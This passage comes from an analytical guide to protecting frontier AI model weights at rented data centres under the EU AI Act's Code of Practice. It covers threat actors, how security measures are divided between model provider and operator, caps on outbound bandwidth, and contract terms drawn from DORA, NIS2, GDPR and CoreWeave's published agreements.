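Many providers publish similar frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares those of 12 companies on topics including weight security. Three of the 12, Amazon, Microsoft and G42, also run data centres for others.

Unlike Anthropic, Google DeepMind used a security scale from the research organisation RAND instead of writing its own list of attackers. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the version that METR compares, recommended a level on that scale, from SL1 to SL5, for each dangerous capability. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 is meant to stop most operations by the leading state hackers.

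Adopting one of RAND's security levels saves drafting, but RAND's report is ambiguous about who counts as an insider. A commenter in the LessWrong thread searched the report for the word "insider" and found one passage that gave company employees as an example, which suggested that others might count. Almost everywhere else, the report mentioned only employees. A provider that writes "SL3" in its Security Goal therefore hasn't said whether it means to stop the operator's technicians. This matters less for Google than for most providers, since it runs many of its own data centres. A tenant needs to add a sentence about the operator's staff.

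### The stolen Microsoft key

An operator can also let attackers in without any of its staff meaning harm. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Secretary of Commerce, on Microsoft's cloud. The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's systems use to create the digital passes that let users into their accounts. This allowed them to make their own passes. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open company and government accounts as well.

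The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, concluded in its 2024 *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The key the hackers used dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it years earlier. Microsoft had been replacing such keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after the process caused an outage. It could not establish how the hackers got the key.

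The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, when it noticed unusual access to its mailboxes in logs available only to customers on a more expensive plan. Victims without those logs had little chance of detecting the intrusion.

Microsoft has since changed the practices at fault, so the case is poor evidence about its security today. The company widened access to the logs, and in September 2024 it reported that it was generating, storing and automatically replacing its signing keys in dedicated security hardware. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so the board is no longer there to examine the next case.

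The hackers took email rather than model weights, but cloud storage accounts rely on the same general kind of digital pass, and a forged one would look to the provider like a legitimate login. This could happen even if the provider's own staff made no mistakes. A Security Goal that names "external threats" should therefore include outsiders who have taken over the operator's powers. Otherwise, the provider will test its defences only against people trying to break in through its own accounts.

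### When a state compels the operator

The state where a machine is located can order the operator to hand over the data on it, and sometimes the operator's home state can too. The best-known power of this kind is the US CLOUD Act of 2018. It requires companies subject to US jurisdiction that provide communication or remote computing services to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if they store it abroad. The Act can therefore reach a copy of the weights stored in Ireland if an American company runs the cloud.

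In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data held under public contracts would never go to US authorities without French approval. He added that this had never happened. Other customers' files are in much the same legal position.

Whether the Act reaches weights is less certain. It works through an older statute on stored communications, which covers the contents of messages and also files that customers send to a service for storage or processing. Weights that a provider uploads to an ordinary cloud account plausibly fall within that description. Three situations are harder:

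- Weights that came into being on a rented cluster were never sent to it by the customer.
- A data centre built for one provider may not be a service offered "to the public", as the statute's definition requires.
- On a model-hosting platform, the operator uses the weights to serve its own customers, which goes beyond storing or processing them for the provider.

Even where the CLOUD Act does not apply, US authorities have other legal tools, such as ordinary search warrants for machines on American soil. The limits on the Act's use are more reassuring than gaps in its coverage. To obtain stored contents, investigators normally need a warrant based on probable cause that they will find evidence of a crime. They might seek weights in a case about stolen trade secrets, for instance, but the Act does not give them general permission to collect valuable technology. If the provider is American,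 the government can go directly to it, so the choice of operator changes little.

For a European provider, the choice matters more. A court can forbid the operator from telling the provider about an order, so the provider might never learn that the operator had handed over a copy of its files. If the provider encrypted the stored files and kept the keys, the operator could hand over only unreadable data, and the CLOUD Act does not itself require companies to be able to decrypt the data they hold. Encrypting stored files does not protect the weights in a running server's memory.

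Other host states may face fewer restraints. Before placing weights in a country, a provider should ask whether a state order needs a judge's approval, whether the operator may contest it, and whether the state owns part of the operator. If the answers are bad, the provider should list the host state as an expected threat actor in the Security Goal for that site. If the provider decides it cannot meet that Goal, it can serve a weaker model from the site, or none.

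### Seizure and attack

A state can also seize the machines. In April 2009 the FBI removed servers from Core IP Networks, a data centre in Dallas, while investigating some of its customers. The company's chief executive said that about 50 businesses lost access to their email and data. Most of them were connected to the suspects only by renting space in the same building. A provider in that position would lose control of every drive the agents removed, so any protection would have to be in place beforehand.

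Data centres have also become military targets. In early March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. Ordinary businesses used the affected services, and OpenAI and others plan much larger clusters in the region.

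A model provider that rents space in a data centre cannot stop a drone attack on it, and "adequate" protection under Article 55 can hardly require it to. The Code is mainly concerned with theft, and destroying a drive does not release the model stored on it. But an attack makes theft easier, because doors are left open, emergency crews replace the usual staff, and damaged drives are taken away in whatever truck is available. The provider may also move its model to another region in a hurry and make copies that nobody records in the register.

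For a site in a conflict zone, a provider can therefore leave military attack out of its Security Goal and still include anyone who might exploit the aftermath. It would need to know beforehand whether it can delete or lock the weights remotely, and whether that still works after the site loses its network connection. Encrypted drives become unreadable once the power fails if the key was never stored in the same building.

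## Dividing the security measures between provider and operator

Once a provider has set its Security Goal, it has to decide who will carry out each measure. At a rented site, the operator has to carry out many of them. The usual starting point is "shared responsibility", the cloud companies' own account of how they split security work with their customers.

### How operators describe the split

Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers everything from the host software down to the buildings. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which covers the operating system inside its virtual servers, its own applications and the settings of the firewall that AWS supplies.

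The division of security work between customer and cloud operator depends on the service. A customer that rents virtual servers has to update their operating systems itself. For S3, a storage service, AWS maintains the operating system, and the customer manages its data, encryption options and access permissions. A model provider that stores its weights in S3 and runs them on virtual servers therefore has a different division of work for each service, even within one account.

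AWS lists physical security among the controls that a customer "fully inherits". It describes patching, configuration and staff training as shared, meaning that each side handles them for its own layer. For example, AWS patches the host and the customer patches the virtual server.

Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* divides responsibility similarly. A customer that rents virtual machines secures the operating system, the applications, its data and the network controls it configures, while Microsoft secures the building, the network hardware and the host machines. For platform services, where Microsoft also runs the operating system, Microsoft marks applications and network controls as "shared" in its summary table without dividing them further. Google Cloud uses a similar split and adds "shared fate", under which it offers customers secure default settings and ready-made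 configurations.

These statements settle who does the basic jobs, such as the tenant setting strong passwords and the operator guarding the building. They are less help with a Security Goal, because they don't specify how well anyone must do those jobs or which attackers the work should stop. A provider that "inherits" AWS's physical security still has to find out whether that security would stop a technician acting alone.

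Shared-responsibility charts also fit some rented sites badly. AWS assumes that it runs the host software, but a provider that rents whole machines in a cluster often runs that software itself. On a model-hosting platform, the customer in the shared-responsibility model is the company that sends prompts. The provider supplies the model and is not a customer, so neither column of the chart covers it.

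### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security guidance for the cloud industry, offers a more detailed division. Version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix, released in June 2026, contains 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*. It comes with a 320-item questionnaire that a company can answer about itself or put to a supplier.

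The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) defines five roles. The provider corresponds to its "model provider", which develops, trains and distributes AI models, and the operator to its "cloud service provider", which delivers the infrastructure that hosts them. The other three roles are for companies that run AI platforms, build applications or use AI services. An operator that sells the model through its own platform probably fills the platform role too, and should answer for both sets of controls. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* explains that the matrix's spreadsheet assigns some controls to one role and marks others as shared.

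The most useful document for a tenant is the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026), because it covers several points that the operators' public statements omit. Auditors should check that the operator:

- has assigned every control to itself, a supplier or the customer, and has resolved any gaps, such as unclear responsibility for data retention
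- reviews that assignment at least once a year and after major changes, such as opening a new data centre, and includes landlords in the review
- regularly shares its records of physical access with tenants
- notifies customers' security contacts when its monitoring system fails, and escalates the alert if its own staff do not acknowledge it
- makes sure that its backup arrangements do not contribute to model theft.

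A provider can ask an operator for each of these even if the operator hasn't adopted the matrix. Adopting it doesn't guarantee that the operator meets the provider's Security Goal, because the guidelines leave much to the auditor's judgement and seldom set a threshold. One exception is that operators should compare hashes of stored models at least once a year. This detects changes to a file but not theft, because copying a file leaves its hash unchanged.

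One entry contains an obvious mistake. The control on output monitoring requires companies to log what AI models produce, but the guidance beneath it directs auditors to check whether the machines' clocks agree. If auditors followed that guidance literally, an operator could pass without anyone examining its output logs.

The matrix also has limits as evidence under the AI Act. Bregkou reports that 50 of the 247 controls match the Act fully, 112 match it partly and 85 have no counterpart in it. She explains the gaps by saying that the Act "does not prescribe infrastructure security", but Article 55(1)(d) expressly covers physical infrastructure. She lists the Act but not the Code among the frameworks she mapped, so a provider using the matrix would itself have to match the controls to Appendix 4 of the Code.

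### Sorting the measures in Appendix 4

Appendix 4, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, has five parts and 25 objectives, each with a measure that achieves it. The table sorts the measures for an ordinary cloud region or a cluster where the operator runs the host software. Numbers in brackets refer to parts of the appendix.

| Who can perform it | Measure | Provider's part | Operator's part |
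|---|---|---|---|
| Provider alone | Access lists and multi-factor authentication for its accounts (4.1, 4.3) | Authorises people and software, and rechecks the list at least every six months | None |
| Provider alone | Review of software interfaces that reach the weights (4.3) | Its security team or automated tools examine the code | None |
| Provider alone | Output rate limits on those interfaces (4.3) | Sets them in its serving software | None |
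| Provider alone | Sandboxes around the model, and checks for tampered training data (4.4) | Isolates the code that the model runs, and tests the data | None beyond ordinary hosting |
| Provider alone | Rewards for finding flaws, and a secure channel for reporting them (4.5) | Covers its own public services | None |
| Operator alone | Restricting and inspecting the building (4.2) | None | Admits only the staff it needs, and looks for unknown people and devices |
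| Operator alone | Vetting, training and testing technicians (4.4, 4.5), with email filters and rules on portable drives (4.1) | None for the operator's staff | Applies these measures as the technicians' employer |
| Operator alone | Monitoring host machines (4.5) | None | Runs detection tools on the host software |
| Both | Control of network access (4.1) | Virtual network and firewall settings | Physical ports, switches and the network for managing machines |
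| Both | Software updates (4.1) | Virtual servers and applications | Host software and firmware |
| Both | Register of copies, and alerts for copying to unmanaged devices (4.2) | Keeps the register and watches its own accounts | Reports drives and duplicates |
| Both | Encryption, with keys in a Trusted Platform Module (4.2) | Creates the keys and sets the conditions for using them | Supplies and maintains the chip |
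| Both | Decryption only into working memory (4.2) | Never writes readable weights to a drive | Never saves the server's memory to a drive |
| Both | Confidential computing (4.2) | Adapts its software | Supplies suitable hardware |
| Both | Few people with direct access to the weights (4.3) | Limits its engineers | Limits its administrators |
| Both | Detection tools on all networks and devices, and a team to respond (4.5) | Virtual servers and its own network | Hosts, switches and storage |
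| Both | External reviews and red-teaming (4.5) | Commissions the testers | Admits them |

The division depends on the hosting arrangement. If the provider rents whole machines, it can monitor the host software itself, and that row becomes the provider's responsibility. On a hosting platform such as Amazon Bedrock, where the provider cannot enter the account that holds its model, the operator is responsible even for the access list.

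**Vetting.** Appendix 4.4 calls for background checks on "employees and contractors" who might reach the weights or the systems that manage access to them. Its stated objective concerns insiders who seek work-related access "with the Signatory", which could be read narrowly to exclude the operator's technicians. Even on that reading, a provider whose Security Goal counts technicians as insiders would still need to have them vetted, or use an equally good measure, to meet the Goal.

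A Trusted Platform Module is a small chip that stores encryption keys and can withhold them if the machine has started with unapproved software. At a rented site, the chip sits on the operator's circuit board, or the host software emulates one for each virtual server. The provider can choose the key and the conditions for releasing it, but relies on the operator to keep a physical chip in sound condition or to ensure that an emulated one behaves as a real chip would.

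Storing the key on the same machine as the weights also gives poor protection if someone steals the entire server. Unless unlocking the drives requires something more, such as a second secret sent over the network, the thief may be able to restart the unmodified machine elsewhere and have it unlock its own drives. A provider can reduce this risk by keeping the master key on its own premises and using the chip mainly to identify the machine requesting it. Because the Code's measure places keys on the chip, a cautious provider would explain this arrangement as an alternative in its Model Report.

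The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to check that operators support customer-controlled keys, and gives "Bring Your Own Key" and "Hold Your Own Key" as examples. With "Bring Your Own Key", the customer normally places its key in the operator's key service, while with "Hold Your Own Key" the key stays outside it. Only "Hold Your Own Key" protects stored weights from an operator bribed or ordered to decrypt them.

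**Detection.** The Code calls for detection tools on "all networks and devices". A tenant of an ordinary cloud cannot do this, because the operator will not let one customer install software on hosts that also serve others. The provider can monitor its virtual servers but needs the operator to monitor the physical machines they run on. The provider's own tools would not detect a technician reading a virtual server's memory through the host software.

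### Two alternatives to operator-only measures

When an operator refuses a measure that only it can perform, Measure 6.2 allows an alternative that achieves the same objective. The two examples below show how hard that condition is to meet.

Suppose an operator rents space in one hall to twelve companies and will not limit entry to the staff needed for the provider's machines. The objective in Appendix 4.2 is to prevent unauthorised physical access to "systems hosting model parameters". On a plain reading, encrypting the drives would not achieve this, because an intruder could still reach the machines. The provider might cite the Code's rule that signatories read it in light of systemic risk, and argue that access to a machine does not matter if the weights on it are unreadable. But on ordinary hardware the weights in a running server's memory are readable, so this argument covers only encrypted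 drives and switched-off machines.

A locked steel cage around the provider's cabinets would be better. The provider would hold the keys, and its own cameras and door sensors would report to its own security team. Strangers could still walk through the hall, but they couldn't reach the machines without breaking in. The measure also includes regular inspections, so the provider's staff would have to search the cage for unknown devices.

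A convincing justification for the cage in the Model Report would list who can open it, describe how firefighters get in, and give the results of a test in which someone tried to enter unnoticed. It would also address equipment outside the cage, especially the network switches and the connections through which the operator manages the machines, because a technician who can control a server from a desk in the next room does not need to get past the lock.

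**Technicians whom the operator will not vet.** An operator might refuse background checks because local employment law restricts them, or because it uses a repair company whose staff change every month. The provider can then arrange the work so that unvetted people never handle a machine with readable weights on it. When a part fails, the steps would be:

1. The provider's software stops sending work to the server, deletes its copy of the encryption key and shuts it down, which empties the memory.
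2. The provider confirms the shutdown and releases the lock on that cabinet only.
3. The technician replaces the part while a vetted escort watches. Any failed drive stays on site for destruction.
4. The provider checks the server's firmware against an approved version before it loads the weights again.

The procedure takes up little server time. If a hall of 1,000 servers needs 20 repairs a day and the procedure adds half an hour to each, the provider loses 10 of the hall's 24,000 daily server-hours, or about 0.04%.

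In the Model Report, the provider would have to justify why a technician with no background check cannot reach readable weights at any step. This is hardest to show for neighbouring servers in the same cabinet, which may still be running, and for emergencies in which nobody waits for an escort. The provider would also have to acknowledge that the procedure depends on the escort, who may work for the operator. The procedure therefore suits a Security Goal that covers a technician acting alone, but not one that covers a technician acting on orders.

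The table's other operator-only measure, monitoring the host machines, has no comparable workaround in an ordinary cloud. The provider has to rent whole machines and monitor them itself, or use hardware that hides the weights from the host.

### Limiting how fast a model can leave

Model weights are much larger than most data stolen over a network, so a limit on outbound traffic makes them slower to steal. Appendix 4 does not list such a limit. Its nearest measure is "output rate limiting" on software interfaces, which restricts how much a program may return to a caller. A cap on the site's network connection also makes the weights harder to extract, and it covers traffic that bypasses those interfaces. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it announced that they included controls of this kind.

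Heron, the model in the example register, fills one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending out a full copy takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. A thief can shorten these times by first rounding each weight from two bytes to half a byte, which makes the model somewhat worse but leaves it useful.

| Outbound speed | Full file, 1 terabyte | Rounded file, 250 gigabytes |
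|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 3 gigabits per second | 44 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |

A low cap is practical because text uses little bandwidth. Suppose Heron's 30 servers in Ireland together send users 100,000 words a second. At six bytes a word, that is 4.8 megabits per second. Even if addresses and formatting multiply the traffic by ten, it fits under a cap of 100 megabits per second. A model that produces video would need a much higher cap, which would protect it less.

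The cap must apply to the site as a whole. If each of the 30 servers may send 100 megabits per second, a thief who controls all of them can send 3 gigabits per second and finish the theft in 44 minutes. A cluster that exchanges training data between buildings needs fast internal links, so its cap should apply at the outer edge. The cap would also slow legitimate transfers. The full copies that Heron's provider sends to the hosting platform and the backup company would each take 22 hours. Accepting the wait is probably wiser than creating an exception that a thief could use.

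The provider can limit its traffic rate by using a gateway, a server it runs that slows any traffic above the cap. An ordinary cloud firewall can't replace the gateway because it usually allows or blocks traffic without slowing it. An attacker who takes over the provider's administrator account can remove the gateway's limit, so the operator should set a second limit on its own router. Different people must control the two limits for this to help, because if the provider can raise the router's limit through the same account, the attacker can too.

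The gateway alerts the provider when traffic is unusually heavy, but some thefts bypass it. A technician might copy the weights from the storage system and send them out over the operator's management network. Only the operator would see that traffic, and only if it monitors that network. The alarm should also track the total volume sent to each destination over weeks, because a thief who sends 10 megabits per second stays well below the cap and finishes in just over nine days.

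The provider can cut the link by shutting down its virtual servers or blocking their traffic, if it still controls its account. The operator can disconnect the whole site at the router, but it may hesitate because its contract promises uninterrupted service and the traffic could be a legitimate backup. The provider should authorise the operator in advance to disconnect the site in defined circumstances and agree not to claim compensation for the lost service.

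If the alarm sounds at once and staff take 45 minutes to cut the connection, a thief copying at 10 gigabits per second will have finished half an hour earlier. At 100 megabits per second, the thief will have about 34 gigabytes, or 3.4% of the full file, which is unlikely to work as a model. Staff can therefore stop the theft only if the cap is low enough. On the faster link, only an automatic cut-off would act in time, and a false alarm would then disconnect the provider's users.

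None of this stops someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

### Where the division usually fails

The Center for Internet Security's *Shared Responsibility for Cloud Security* advises that network controls and physical security "need clear owners". eSecurity Planet's *Cloud Security* adds that customers who misunderstand their obligations are likely to leave gaps. Neither is strong evidence of how often such gaps occur, but it is easy to see how they could arise at a rented site.

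**A task may go undone because each company thinks the other does it.** Firmware updates on rented whole machines are a likely example. The provider may assume that the operator installs them, because the operator owns the hardware. The operator may assume that the provider does, because the provider has full control of the machine. Both can cite the shared-responsibility model, since it divides patching between "infrastructure" and "guest" and a whole machine has no guest. A table with a column for each company does not solve this if both write "shared". Each task needs one named person who does it and a record of when that person last did it.

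**The provider can change a setting but never does.** AWS leaves customers to configure its firewall, and a new set of rules normally allows all outbound traffic. A provider that never changes this has no control over outbound traffic at the firewall, even though the operator has met its obligations. The Cloud Security Alliance warns auditors that developers "often accept defaults" and wants operators to make the defaults safe. The provider can protect itself by writing down the settings it expects and having software compare them with the real ones every day. This would also catch a rule that an engineer loosened for a test and forgot to restore.

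**An alert reaches only one party.** For example, a cabinet door opens and a server inside it restarts. The operator sees the door alarm and finds a repair ticket that seems to explain it. The provider sees the restart and blames a software fault, since servers restart often. Someone with both records would notice that the repair ticket was for a different cabinet. Sharing door records once a month would arguably satisfy the Alliance's guideline, but it would reveal the mismatch long after the weights were stolen.

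As Microsoft's customers found in the 2023 intrusion, the logs needed to detect an attack may cost extra. Before moving a model onto an operator's infrastructure, a provider should establish which of the operator's logs it will receive, how quickly and at what price. It should also ask the operator to trigger a harmless test alert from time to time, at night and without warning the people on duty. If the provider's security team doesn't get a call, the alert isn't working, even if the responsibility table assigns someone to make that call.

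## Passing security requirements down through contracts

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act binds only the provider, not the data centre's operator. The provider can order its own staff to search a hall, watch the doors and shred failed drives, but it has no such authority over the operator's technicians. It needs the operator to agree to these tasks, so it has to write them into the contract for the computing power.

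The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to have a written agreement with each supplier. Under Article 25(4), the agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*). The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that the rule lets companies that build on others' products meet their own obligations in full.

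As adopted in 2024, the Act's chapter on general-purpose models (Articles 51 to 56) does not require providers to have written agreements with their suppliers. It does require a written mandate when a provider outside the EU appoints a representative. There is no sign that the 2026 amendments added a requirement for supplier agreements.

Those amendments added "AI model" to the supplies that Article 25(4) lists. If a recruitment company builds Heron, the example model, into its ranking software, Heron's provider must agree in writing to help that company. Heron's provider has no matching right against the data centre where Heron runs. The data centre arguably also supplies a service "used" in the ranking software, but the recruitment company would then be entitled to the agreement, not Heron's provider.

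The Code leaves the same gap. In a recital of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise that cooperating with licensees and downstream companies is important and may involve agreements to share information. A model-hosting platform might count as a licensee, but the recital does not mention companies that only supply computers.

### The terms a provider needs

The table lists the main terms. One of them, flow-down, requires the operator to impose the other terms on its own suppliers, such as the landlord, the guards and the repair firm.

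| Subject | What the operator should promise | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted locations | To keep weights only at listed addresses, and to ask before adding one | Backup sites and repair depots |
| Staff vetting | To check the background of everyone who can reach the machines, before their first shift | Temporary staff |
| Physical access | To admit only people on an agreed list, and to share door records promptly | Visiting executives |
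| Incident notice | To phone the provider's security team within hours of suspecting a break-in | A deadline that starts only when the operator has confirmed the break-in |
| Audit | To admit the provider or its auditor, sometimes at short notice | Rooms that the landlord controls |
| Subcontractors | To use none without written approval | Landlords and the operator's sister companies |
| Flow-down | To impose these terms on its suppliers, and make them do the same | Proof that it has done so |
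| Exit | To delete every copy by a fixed date, and destroy drives it cannot erase | Backups that outlive the contract |
| AI Office | To supply records and answers in time for the provider's own deadlines | Confidentiality clauses that forbid disclosure |

The contract should list the addresses where the operator may store the weights, because a clause that permits storage in "Ireland" would let the operator move them between buildings with different landlords. In an ordinary cloud region, the operator may refuse to disclose the addresses. The provider could then accept the operator's promise to stay within the region and tell the provider about any new landlord, as long as the provider encrypts the stored files and keeps the key elsewhere.

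The exit terms should require the operator to keep guarding the copies, reporting break-ins and admitting inspectors after the contract ends, until it has confirmed the final deletion. Otherwise, if a lease ends on 31 March and the operator deletes its last backup on 30 April, the operator may owe the provider no security during April, even though Commitment 6 of the Code still applies to the provider.

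Providers need to consider confidentiality before signing, because commercial contracts often make their own terms secret. Under Measure 7.7, signatories give the AI Office their Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires redactions. A provider that may not disclose its operator's promises would struggle to explain in that report how it protects a rented site. The Code is more lenient about outside security reviews, which signatories supply under Measure 7.4 only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A provider could therefore follow the Code without the AI Office ever receiving the best evidence about the site. A clause explicitly allowing the provider to disclose the contract and any test results to the AI Office avoids both problems.

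### Similar terms in other EU laws

An operator can't easily dismiss these terms as unworkable, because EU law already requires many of them in other fields.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms. Its Article 30, reproduced in Advisera's *Article 30*, requires a basic set of terms in all their technology contracts and a longer set in contracts for services that support "critical or important functions".

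The NIS2 directive sets cybersecurity duties for companies in important sectors. Its implementing regulation 2024/2690 covers cloud and data-centre operators and lists terms for their contracts with suppliers.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when one company, the processor, handles personal data for another, the controller. Under its flow-down rule, Article 28(4), a processor that hires a second processor must impose the same data protection obligations on it. The first processor remains fully liable to the controller if the second fails to meet them.

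| Subject | DORA, Article 30 | NIS2 regulation, point 5.1.4 | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obtain the terms | Financial firm | Operator, from its own suppliers | Controller, and processors that hire others |
| Locations | Regions or countries, with advance notice of changes | Not listed | Transfers abroad only on the controller's instructions |
| Staff vetting | Not listed | Background checks | A promise of confidentiality |
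| Incidents | Help at no extra cost or at a price fixed beforehand | Notice without undue delay | Notice without undue delay (Article 33) |
| Audit | Unrestricted access for critical functions | Right to audit or to receive audit reports | Audits, including inspections |
| Subcontractors | Whether allowed for critical functions, and on what conditions | Security requirements for subcontractors | Written authorisation and the same obligations |
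| Exit | Return of data, and a transition period for critical functions | Retrieval and disposal of information | Deletion or return |
| Authorities | Full cooperation | Not listed | Cooperation on request (Article 31) |

DORA is the best model for an audit clause. For critical functions, it lets the financial firm, an auditor the firm appoints and the supervisor inspect the site and copy essential documents. The operator may not use its other contracts to limit these rights. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties may agree on another form of assurance. An operator with hundreds of tenants in a hall will probably invoke that exception.

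Local law can also prevent suppliers from meeting contractual requirements, or suppliers may claim that it does. A question submitted to the EU's financial supervisors, recorded in EIOPA's *DORA 134*, included the claim that Finnish telecoms law prevents network companies from granting the access that DORA requires. The supervisors rejected the question, so they did not assess the claim.

DORA's exit rules suit a model provider less well, because they are mainly meant to keep a bank operating. The Dutch financial supervisor AFM explains that exit strategies have to consider disruption, declining quality and early termination. Article 30 requires the return of data and, for critical functions, a transition period, but it does not mention deletion. A model provider usually has other copies of its weights, so it mainly needs the operator's copies destroyed.

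The table shows only that DORA requires conditions on subcontracting. Regulation 2025/532, reproduced by Springlex (2025), specifies what a financial firm must assess, taking into account its size and complexity. Model providers have no equivalent guidance.

The NIS2 regulation also applies to the contract between the operator and its landlord. This could help the provider, which does not sign the lease but can ask an operator covered by the regulation which of the eight listed terms the lease contains and why any are missing. The operator may have good reason to leave some out, because the regulation requires the terms only "where appropriate" and accepts audit reports in place of an audit.

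DLA Piper's *NIS2 Directive explained part 3 supply chain security* (2025) advises companies to assess the risk from each supplier first, then pass security requirements down to the suppliers whose risk warrants it. An operator could leave out its landlord at the first step, because it assesses the risk to its own network, and a guard who can reach one customer's cabinets may seem to pose little threat to that. The regulation also governs relations with direct suppliers only, which excludes a security firm hired by the landlord. NIS2 may not apply at all to a cluster in Texas.

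The GDPR reaches further down the chain, but only for personal data. Users' prompts usually qualify. The weights might too, since the European Data Protection Board said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, but it would be unwise to base their security on that argument. The operator has to sign a data processing agreement anyway, so it is simpler to state in the main contract that the agreement's rules on subcontractors, incidents and deletion also cover the weights.

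### What published contracts contain

CoreWeave rents out clusters of AI processors. Its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission include contracts with OpenAI and Meta. These show terms that large buyers have obtained, although CoreWeave removed some of the most useful details.

OpenAI signed CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* in May 2025. About a week later, Ludlow (2025) reported in *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal* that OpenAI would pay up to $4 billion through 2029. By September, OpenAI's deals with CoreWeave were worth up to about $22.4 billion, according to CoreWeave (2025).

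The agreement covers "bare metal", meaning whole machines on which OpenAI runs its own software. CoreWeave may not look at the data on them unless the law compels it to, in which case it must warn OpenAI in writing and help it seek a protective order. CoreWeave needs OpenAI's approval to subcontract any important part of the service, unless it uses a sister company, and it is responsible for subcontractors' mistakes as if they were its own. It may suspend the service when OpenAI asks, which would help a model provider that wants a site disconnected during a theft.

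The definition of a "Security Incident" includes any unauthorised entry to a subcontractor's facility associated with OpenAI's confidential information, so OpenAI does not have to show that the intruder accessed any data. But the contract lists subcontractors and suppliers separately, and a landlord that only leases out a building might count as a supplier. If so, a break-in there would be a Security Incident only if someone lost, disclosed or accessed confidential information. A provider can avoid this doubt by naming the landlord in the definition.

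Several details that a reader would need are missing from the public version:

- CoreWeave has to report an incident "without undue delay", but it redacted the words that follow, which probably set a deadline. OpenAI's own deadline for reporting incidents to CoreWeave is visible, at 72 hours.
- The amounts of the liability caps and the names of the approved subcontractors are redacted.
- The filing lists an exhibit of security standards but does not include it.

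The main text requires safeguards at least as strict as those CoreWeave uses for its own data, and no weaker than recognised industry standards. It does not specify permitted sites or background checks, or give OpenAI a right to inspect the halls, though the exhibit or the separate order forms may do so.

Anything stricter counts as a request for a new feature, which OpenAI pays for at cost plus a profit margin. CoreWeave may decline if the request is technically or commercially impracticable, and the two companies then meet within ten days to look for an alternative. These terms matter when a Security Goal rises as models improve. A provider that decides next year to defend against technicians acting on orders would have to buy the extra protection at a price it does not yet know, and might not get it.

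OpenAI may test CoreWeave's systems by trying to break into them, but it must hand over the results, most of which then become CoreWeave's confidential information. The contract's terms are also confidential. Either company may disclose confidential information if law or regulation requires it. A formal request from the AI Office would probably count as such a requirement. A Model Report is less clearly required by law because the Code is voluntary, so OpenAI might have to ask CoreWeave's permission before including its findings in one.

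CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta differs in ways that matter for the security of model weights. CoreWeave must report an incident "immediately", and no later than a deadline that CoreWeave redacted. It must also take "appropriate steps" to make its staff and approved subcontractors follow the security standards that apply to their work. This passes the standards down to subcontractors, but it is a weaker commitment than accepting responsibility for every subcontractor's mistake.

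Under the Meta contract, a breach of physical safeguards counts as an incident if it would be one under data privacy and security laws. Forcing a door near cabinets that hold only model weights might not meet that test, although access to the weights would still count. When the contract ends, Meta can ask CoreWeave to delete Meta's data, but CoreWeave first has a recovery period, whose length is redacted. Readable copies could therefore remain on CoreWeave's drives after Meta has left.

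CoreWeave also may not tell regulators about an incident without Meta's approval, unless the law requires it. Customers have good reasons to want this control, but the AI Act does not require the operator to report incidents. If other providers' contracts had a similar clause, the AI Office would therefore depend on the provider to tell it about a break-in.

Smaller customers usually have to accept an operator's standard terms. Under these, the operator commonly promises reasonable security, lets customers choose a region, offers auditors' reports instead of visits, and caps its liability at what the customer paid for the affected service over the past year. At a typical cloud price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, Heron's one-terabyte file would cost about $23 a month to store, so the cap would be about $276 if a thief took the file from the storage service.

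### How late the provider can learn of a break-in

Suppose Heron's Texas landlord finds at nine on a Monday morning that someone broke into the hall overnight. Under the lease, the landlord has 72 hours to tell the cloud company, which then has 72 hours to tell the provider. If both companies use all their time, the provider learns of the break-in at nine on Sunday morning, six days after the landlord did, even though neither company has broken its contract.

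Under Measure 9.3, a signatory must send the AI Office an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. In this example, the five days might not start until Sunday, in which case the report would be due the following Friday.

| After the landlord's discovery | Two 72-hour terms | Landlord phones both companies within 4 hours |
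|---|---|---|
| Cloud company learns | 3 days | 4 hours |
| Provider learns | 6 days | 4 hours |
| Initial report due | 11 days | 5 days and 4 hours |

The provider does not miss the Code's deadline just because the chain is slow. But Commitment 9 also requires appropriate processes for tracking and reporting incidents without undue delay, and the AI Office could reasonably ask why the provider accepted contract terms that leave it unaware of an incident for six days.

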